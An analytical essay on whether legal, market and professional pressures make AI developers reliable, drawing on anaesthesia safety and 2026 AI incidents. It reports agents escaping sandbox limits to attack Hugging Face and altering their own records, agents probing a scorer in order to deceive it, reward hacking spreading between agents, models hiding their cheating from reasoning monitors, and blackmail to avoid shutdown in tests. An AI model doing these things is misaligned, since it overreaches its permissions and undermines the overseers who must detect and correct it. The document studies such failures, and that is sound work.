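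Many of the people whom AI could harm are not customers, so they cannot punish a developer by cancelling a subscription. If a fraudster uses an AI model to steal someone's savings, the fraudster may be a satisfied customer of the developer, while the victim has never been one. As with the rating agencies, the people who pay the provider are not the people who depend on its care. A developer's reputation among its customers therefore does little to protect others, unless customers care about strangers or fear that a scandal will affect them.

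Developers often know the most about their own failures. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) point out that a developer has little reason to share its incidents because doing so harms its reputation, especially if it cannot trust its competitors to share theirs. Some developers share them anyway. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. But a company that discloses more may look worse than one that discloses nothing.

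Avin and colleagues suggest that developers could report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require disclosure. This would help engineers at other developers avoid the same mistakes, but it would not help customers choose between developers, because they would not learn whose model had failed. Avin and colleagues also recommend audits by outsiders who can see confidential material and publish their conclusions. Independent assessors have since begun to work inside some AI companies. An audit gives customers something close to Kandori's label, since they can act on the result without understanding the model.

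Competition between developers may further weaken the effect of reputation. In the table above, the clinic stopped being honest when it valued next year's money at 0.8 of this year's instead of 0.9, although everyone would still have heard about its skimping. A developer that expects the market to be decided within two or three years may care very little about its reputation in ten years, while one that expects to sell to hospitals and banks for decades has much more to protect.

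### Pressure on developers in autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

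This is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost to avoid releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests, but it is weaker evidence that reputation for safety was the reason. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits, or its staff may have thought the release wrong. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so ordinary concern for customers could have led to the same decision. The cost was also limited, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be whether a developer withholds a model that customers love and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

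Staff can judge a developer's safety better than customers can, and some left that autumn. The Center for AI Safety (2026), a research and advocacy group, reported in issue 81 of its newsletter that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Speaking for himself, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

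A resignation can hurt a developer because the company loses someone with scarce skills and the public hears a warning from a person who has seen the work from inside. In Shapira's terms, an insider makes bad news more credible and can say whether a failure was an accident or a habit. But two prominent departures don't establish that either company struggled to hire replacements. If the people most worried about safety leave, those who remain may put less pressure on management. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted that trade-off in October, when he urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

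In November, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety challenged its public image by organising a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that the signers mainly objected to Anthropic warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

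The timing was well chosen, because a company about to sell shares has reason to care what investors think. But the signers included both people who want AI development to go faster and people who want it to stop, and signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a contract. The statement and the resignations show that a developer can lose the confidence of many experts while people continue to find its models useful, and neither is evidence that customers left.

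The statement also illustrates how a developer's reputation can suffer more for breaking a promise than for the conduct itself. Anthropic had presented itself as unusually careful, so critics could compare what it did with what it had said. They could not have made the same criticism of a developer that had never promised to pause. If other companies mainly learn from the episode to promise less, customers will have even less to judge them by.

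A business that agreed with the signers would also have needed another provider to switch to. If it had considered moving from Anthropic to OpenAI that autumn, it would have learned that OpenAI had just shelved a model for failing safety tests and that OpenAI's former head of safety reporting was criticising the company in public. The business could have read the shelved release as a sign of danger or of care. Without better information about both companies, it would probably have chosen the model that performed best on the work it needed done.

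## Licensing, insurers, colleagues and professional motives

Customers rarely know enough to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Patients know just as little about surgeons, but by the time a surgeon meets a patient, teachers have watched her operate, a board has licensed her and a hospital has hired her. These checks happen before she can harm the patient, whereas lawsuits and lost business come afterwards.

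### Checks before any harm occurs

A surgeon trains for years under people who can stop her from advancing. They see things that patients don't, such as whether she asks for help when an operation goes wrong. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues found in 2005 that doctors disciplined by American licensing boards were much more likely than other doctors to have behaved unprofessionally at medical school, which suggests that some unreliability is visible early. Selection keeps unreliable people out instead of giving them a reason to change, as deterrence does, so a profession could be reliable even if penalties had no effect on anyone in it.

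A licensing board can also end a career. That threat should matter even to a fully insured surgeon, since her insurer will pay damages but will not replace the income she loses with her licence. But boards rely heavily on complaints, so they miss many of the failures that patients don't notice, and they seldom revoke licences. Economists have found clearer evidence that licensing raises prices than that it improves quality.

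Colleagues are better placed to notice bad work. Hospital doctors meet to review deaths and complications, and an anaesthetist is in the room while the surgeon operates. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin became worried around 1990 that too many babies were dying after heart surgery, a pattern the parents could not see. He collected figures and warned colleagues, but for years nobody with the power to stop the operations acted, and the surgery continued until 1995. Bolsin eventually moved to Australia. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, later struck off one of the surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor.

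People learn from failures that harm nobody only if somebody reports them. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Several weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. It gives up some deterrence to hear about failures that pilots would otherwise hide.

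American states make a similar trade when they keep many hospital peer-review records out of malpractice suits. Doctors can discuss their mistakes more frankly, but injured patients lose evidence.

Insurers have money at stake, and unlike courts they can set conditions in advance. They can refuse to cover a doctor who will not adopt a precaution, or charge her more. They also see claims from thousands of doctors, so they can spot patterns in accidents that a single hospital might see only once in ten years.

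### How anaesthesia became safer

Anaesthetists often paralyse a patient's muscles, so a machine has to breathe for her. If the breathing tube comes loose, or goes into the gullet instead of the windpipe, she can suffer brain damage within minutes. Until the 1980s anaesthetists watched for these problems mainly by checking the patient's colour, chest movements, pulse and blood pressure, some of which change only when she is already in danger.

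In the mid-1970s and again in the mid-1980s, American malpractice premiums rose steeply and some insurers stopped offering cover. Anaesthetists were among the doctors who paid the most. Anaesthetic accidents were uncommon, but they could kill or brain-damage a healthy person having a minor operation, and the awards were large. In 1982 an ABC television documentary said that thousands of Americans would die or suffer brain damage from such accidents.

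Research on these accidents had started before the second crisis. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues interviewed anaesthetists about their errors and near misses, using a method from aviation. They found that most preventable incidents involved human error, though badly designed equipment often made those errors more likely. Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in the 1980s, made safety a priority for the profession and helped set up a foundation devoted to it.

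The society also began the Closed Claims Project, in which insurers opened their files on finished malpractice claims to anaesthetists, who read them to work out what had gone wrong. The largest group of serious injuries came from breathing failures, and the reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of them. Lawsuits had produced a detailed record of rare accidents, although it left out patients who never filed a claim.

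Harvard's teaching hospitals controlled a shared insurer, and a review of its anaesthesia claims supported the same conclusion. In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, for example, and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The national society adopted its own standards in 1986, and by the early 1990s these required two newer devices, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph. The oximeter is a clip that estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger. The capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which quickly reveals a breathing tube misplaced in the gullet.

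*To Err Is Human* (US Institute of Medicine, 1999) put anaesthetic deaths at two per 10,000 operations in the early 1980s and about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (Robert Lagasse, 2002) disputed this, reporting roughly one death in 13,000 in more recent records and noting that studies define an anaesthetic death in different ways. Counting only healthy patients killed by the anaesthetic alone gives a far lower figure than counting every death to which it contributed. Anaesthetists' insurance premiums are easier to measure. Some insurers gave discounts to anaesthetists who used the new monitors, and by the mid-2000s the average premium, adjusted for inflation, was well below what it had been twenty years earlier.

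### What made anaesthesia safer

Liability gave anaesthetists an urgent reason to act, and they used the insurers' files to help decide what to do. Liability is weak elsewhere in medicine because few injured patients sue. Anaesthesia avoids this problem because a family will ask questions if a healthy woman goes in for a minor operation and never wakes up.

But obstetricians and neurosurgeons faced high premiums too, without a comparable fall in claims. Anaesthetists had an advantage because many of their worst accidents shared a cause that a machine could detect. They could therefore change what they did, which is one of the six conditions for consequences to work.

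The evidence for the machines is also fairly indirect. In 1993 Jakob Møller and colleagues reported a trial in which they randomly assigned more than 20,000 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Anaesthetists with oximeters detected many more episodes of low oxygen, but the researchers found no clear difference in deaths. Oximeters could still save lives, because the trial was too small to detect a rare benefit. If they saved one patient in 10,000, the expected difference between the two groups would be about one death.

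Deaths were also falling before the standards. In 2012, Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and found that deaths caused solely by anaesthesia fell most between the period before 1970 and the 1970s and 1980s. Better drugs and training probably explain part of that drop. Nobody can say exactly how much liability contributed to the decline, because there was no comparable group of American anaesthetists who faced no lawsuits. Liability may have led the profession to act sooner, but it did not create the monitors, and an angry profession could have spent all its effort lobbying for caps on damages instead of improving safety.

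### Surgeons who learned their own results

Pierce and Cooper seem to have cared about patients' deaths as well as insurance premiums. The second premise of the argument from consequences is that much of providers' reliability comes from the consequences they face. If many doctors are like Pierce and Cooper, that premise may overstate the effect of penalties.

The economist Jonathan Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tried to separate the two motives by studying Pennsylvania's report cards on heart bypass surgeons. The report cards informed patients, who could go elsewhere. They also showed each surgeon how her results compared with those expected for patients as ill as hers, which she may not have known.

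Kolstad modelled how patients chose surgeons and used the model to estimate how much each surgeon could gain financially from better results once the report cards came out. He then compared how surgeons responded to this incentive with how they responded to learning that they had done worse than expected. Both responses reduced deaths, but the response to the information was about four times as large.

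This is good evidence that surgeons do not improve only to attract patients. It is weaker evidence that they act from conscience, because Kolstad's "intrinsic" motivation is whatever remains after he accounts for demand. A surgeon with a bad score might also be embarrassed in front of colleagues, or worry about what her hospital would do. The surgeons had also been through years of selection, which may favour people who care about doing the job well.

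The finding also suggests that good motives alone are not enough. The surgeons presumably cared about their patients before the report cards appeared, but they improved after they learned how they were doing. A provider's conscience, like a lawsuit, can correct a failure only if someone notices it. This is partly encouraging for AI, because engineers who care about safety may fix a problem once they know about it, even if nobody threatens to sue. But engineers may need their employer's permission to do so, whereas surgeons can usually decide for themselves to operate more carefully.

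### A licence for AI engineers

In 2025 the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposed making AI engineering a licensed profession, to give engineers more independence from their employers. She traces harmful AI to engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or have instructions not to. Her leading example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced within months, some in under four weeks, to help hospitals with COVID-19. Researchers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, though hospitals were already using some.

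Under her proposal, anyone building commercial AI products would need a licence, which would require standard training and proof of competence. Engineers would write binding technical and ethical standards for different uses, and professional tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues or the public. Engineers who broke the standards could lose their livelihoods. An engineer ordered to release an unsafe product could therefore refuse on the grounds that it would be malpractice. The company could not easily replace her with someone willing to release it, because the replacement would also need a licence.

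The proposal is most convincing for the COVID-19 tools, because competent statisticians already knew how to avoid those errors. An examiner would find it harder to decide what to ask someone who trains the most advanced models, since even leading researchers disagree about how to make them safe. Anaesthetists could require a capnograph because it could detect a misplaced breathing tube, but AI engineers have no equally dependable instrument to require.

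Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, doubts for a related reason that courts should treat AI engineers as professionals yet. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can decide that a whole industry has been careless. In a professional malpractice case, it may ask only whether the defendant departed from customary practice in the field. Choi thinks this deference suits occupations that meet three tests:

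1. The work requires subjective judgment, because the field is an inexact art.
2. Those judgments carry a high risk of bad outcomes.
3. The occupation is vital to society.

He accepts that AI can cause serious harm but argues that it had not become essential and that experts on deep learning may come to agree on methods more than ordinary software developers do. He therefore prefers strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply ordinary negligence where experts agree on what good work requires, and the malpractice standard where they do not.

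Sharma replies that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession, because a profession would force engineers to develop standards. Medicine developed in roughly this way, but a profession can agree on bad standards. If courts deferred to custom while most developers tested their models too little, a developer could defend itself by showing that it had tested as much as most others. A licensing system would need outsiders who could challenge the profession's standards.

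Licensing would also cover less of the work as AI does more of it. A tribunal can hold an engineer responsible for a decision she made, but it is less clear what she should be held responsible for if she approved one of a thousand changes that an AI system wrote.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders used to test most models after training, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it, and many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose so early in development that tests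 of the final model could not have caught it.

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to give outside assessors employee-like access. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six assessors had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

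OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work. The other two assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

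| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts |
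| What OpenAI can keep out of the report | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and any result about a model used only inside the company |
| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment, and it can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

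Critics have focused on how little the assessors can learn from OpenAI's staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. An employee in Bolsin's position might well keep quiet under those terms. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

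METR spent 11 weeks from August studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests.

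Inside access revealed a difference between what Anthropic had published and what it knew. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that was less confident and accepted that the speed-up might be more than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. The public statement was consistent with that number but gave readers the wrong impression.

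METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Whether the assessors make AI transparent

Anthropic became more transparent to METR's staff, but everyone else largely had to take METR's word for what the staff saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot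 check METR's reasoning, so they rely on the assessors as a substitute for transparency.

Patients who rely on a licensing board trust it to review evidence they don't see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety is not ready for this kind of private review, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company's books in private because they broadly agree on what accurate books look like. When experts are still working out what the evidence means, hiding most of it from them slows the development of any standard. Anthropic answers that some of its information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. That danger is a good reason to withhold some details, but commercial sensitivity could justify hiding almost anything.

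The assessors also cannot fully overcome the opacity of the models themselves. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. If the company does not know why a model behaves as it does, evaluators who understand as much as the company will not know either. Transluce will be able to read the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out before they answer, and Goodfire will examine their internal workings directly. Either method might catch a problem that ordinary tests miss, but neither can yet fully explain why a model acts as it does.

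Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw whatever authority it has given METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence of independence, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money.

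Much of the system that oversees surgeons still has no real counterpart in AI. Engineers need no licence to train a model, and no tribunal of their peers can bar them from the work. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state and protects some employees who raise concerns, but developers have nothing as well established as the pilots' system for sharing near misses without punishment. Insurers have no archive of AI accidents comparable to the files that the anaesthetists read. An assessor who concludes that a model is dangerous can warn the company's board and publish part of the evidence, but cannot order the company to stop using the model.

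## Whether pressure on a developer reaches the model's behaviour

A surgeon who fears a lawsuit can take more care the next time she operates. A company that fears one has to change how its model behaves, and its means are training, testing and limits on what the model can reach. For a penalty to make the model more reliable, people at the company have to:

1. find out that the model misbehaved;
2. decide that fixing it is worth the cost and delay;
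3. find a change that stops the misbehaviour;
4. check that the change also works in situations unlike the one that went wrong;
5. restrict the model wherever it does not.

The threat of a penalty mainly affects a company's decision to spend money. It may also make the company look harder for failures, but it cannot give engineers a technique that nobody has invented.

### Having nothing to lose

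*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI stands outside the system that corrects people. According to the essay, we cannot see one another's intentions, so trust between people rests on the group, which notices when somebody breaks a norm and pushes back. This pressure works through the pain of guilt and the fear of exclusion, which we probably feel because our ancestors could survive only with other people's help. The essay cites experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people paid to punish those who did not cooperate, although they gained nothing material by it. Cooperation lasted where such punishment was possible and collapsed where it was not.

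A model feels no guilt and has no stake in its own survival. Training does give it something to lose, which is reward, the score that training pushes the model to increase. The essay treats reward as different from guilt because a designer wrote it, whereas guilt formed over a very long time among creatures that needed each other. When a model's trained behaviour breaks down, nothing inside it counteracts the failure. Better written rules would not help, since nobody has ever put most of what restrains humans into words. A bare wish to survive would not help either, since it would only give the model a motive to deceive people. The essay presents all this as a hypothesis.

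The essay explains well enough why a model would not mind a lawsuit. But bridges and aircraft cannot fear a lawsuit either, and people rely on them partly because their makers would pay for a collapse or a crash. The essay mentions bridges, and answers that what matters is pain's role in correcting a group. But people can do the correcting for a bridge, as when an inspector finds a crack and an owner who could be sued repairs it. The essay even accepts that people keep present AI in line from outside, which is all the argument from consequences needs.

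The comparison with bridges has a different weakness. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear and build it to bear more. If it fails anyway, she can usually find out why. An AI model might also find ways around its safeguards, which a bridge can't do. So the reply works for AI only if developers can produce the behaviour they want about as dependably as engineers can produce a strong bridge.

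### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on very hard computer-security problems. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks by acting on computers, and most were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Agents got round both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

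OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents using the internet and leaving each other messages. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how much the agents were communicating. Staff repaired the system and restarted the tests. The agents' attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. One of OpenAI's security alarms went off on 19 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible.

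OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. The company estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Liability ought to discourage this kind of lapse, because the company only had to use a precaution it already had.

Anthropic found its own cases by searching old records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had broken into real systems in three incidents during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September Anthropic said that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and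 found nothing else as serious.

An outsider caught another case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described milder conduct. Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies, and had submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and reported the incidents to the White House and each agency. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*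 (2026) reported that the police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip did little damage, but the delay is a problem if lawsuits are supposed to discipline developers. Someone who reads a false tip probably won't guess that a language model wrote it during a company's internal work. In most of these cases, only the developer had records that could connect the harm to a model. If the developer doesn't search them, the victim may never learn whom to blame.

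### What the companies changed

Both companies acted within weeks of discovering the incidents. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. It began requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alarms, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

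These changes required real sacrifices, and neither company waited for a court order. They are therefore good evidence that public exposure, or alarm at what had happened, can make a developer act. It is harder to say how much the prospect of paying damages contributed. Advocacy groups went to court only after the changes, and Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites several of these incidents.

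Most of the changes restrain models without altering what they would do if the restraints failed. Such restraints can still help a lot, just as a checklist helps a pilot without changing the pilot's character. In a later test, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get. But restraints have to cover every use of the model, and in July OpenAI's did not cover its internal tests.

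### Whether training produces the intended behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in scenarios like the test. The model's rate of misconduct, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

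Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values worked better, cutting the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of situation. A company under pressure to fix the blackmail problem could still have announced a large improvement based on the test and stopped there. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

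Training that looked nothing like the test was more successful. One set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, matched the earlier improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. So training can change a model's behaviour in situations it did not cover, and it seems to work best when the examples teach the model why an action is wrong.

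These were experiments on older models, though, and Anthropic designed both the training and the audits. Anthropic evidently did not think the encouraging results it published in May had solved the problem. In December, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

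Anthropic's investigation of the security incidents supports the same conclusion. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They searched its training for the source of the bias and found no single cause.

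In a simulated version of the episode, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks additional alignment training probably explains some of the improvement. A bridge builder with comparable results would not get permission to open the bridge, though the comparison is a little harsh because the researchers deliberately recreated the conditions in which things had gone wrong, and few customers ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

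OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid a second incident after July, but it still had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It released a later model in November, which suggests that a motivated developer can make progress, though not always on schedule.

### How agents learn from one another's cheating

Training sometimes causes the fault, because models can learn reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common while it was training a model that contributed to the July attack, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. Its agents also rarely gave up. The 898 security problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other. The company now rewards models for recognising that a task is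 impossible and stopping.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and correct code could not pass it. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions.

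The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and almost always rejected | 34% |
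| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning against it | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

Publicity normally makes a penalty more effective, because other people see what happened to the offender. Here the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and a third of the agents who saw them still cheated. This only partly tests deterrence, since a rejected agent lost just one submission. The record also contained working code for passing a test that honest code could not pass. Vaid thinks that agents treated acceptance as permission, but acknowledges that they may also have copied cheats because the record showed them how. Either way, a company that catches misconduct but leaves a record of it where other agents can read it may help the misconduct spread.

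Other results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so at least one developer had trained a model that did not copy the cheat. However, Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. In another experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after a second. The habit also largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, a remedy hospitals don't have for a surgeon who has learned bad habits from a colleague.

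Vaid used only programming tasks with one faulty test, and planted the initial cheat in most experiments. But OpenAI described similar behaviour in July. One agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent gave it permission. Some agents refused to take part.

### Faults that pressure can hide

Customers and courts react to failures they can see. The cheapest response for a developer is to train away those failures, and experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that this may change little else. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 22% of difficult situations, and that the developer's tests cover a tenth of the kinds of situation it will meet. Training on the tests reduces misconduct to 1% in those situations and has no effect elsewhere. The measured rate falls by 95%, but the overall rate falls only from 22% to 19.9%. If the company then trusts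 its tests and gives the model more freedom, total harm could rise.

This resembles the hospital that does little to prevent unnecessary operations because nobody will sue over them, except that the developer may not know what it is neglecting. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training, but they also have to keep inventing new ones. Anthropic has reported progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but in a later set of case studies, agents altered records, hid a change to code and coached a human to act for them. These cases show that passing the old tests was not enough to rule out other misconduct, though nobody has shown that training moved the misconduct from the old scenarios to the new ones.

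Pressure on the model itself can have worse effects, because penalising visible cheating also rewards hidden cheating. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention in its reasoning.

The July incident also included concealment. Something like the prospect of detection influenced the agents, but it led them to hide their cheating. According to METR and Redwood Research, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers they needed before they attacked Hugging Face. They expected the automatic scorer to reject answers not reached in the intended way, and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They also altered records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer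 never checked how answers were reached, so the effort could not have improved their scores.

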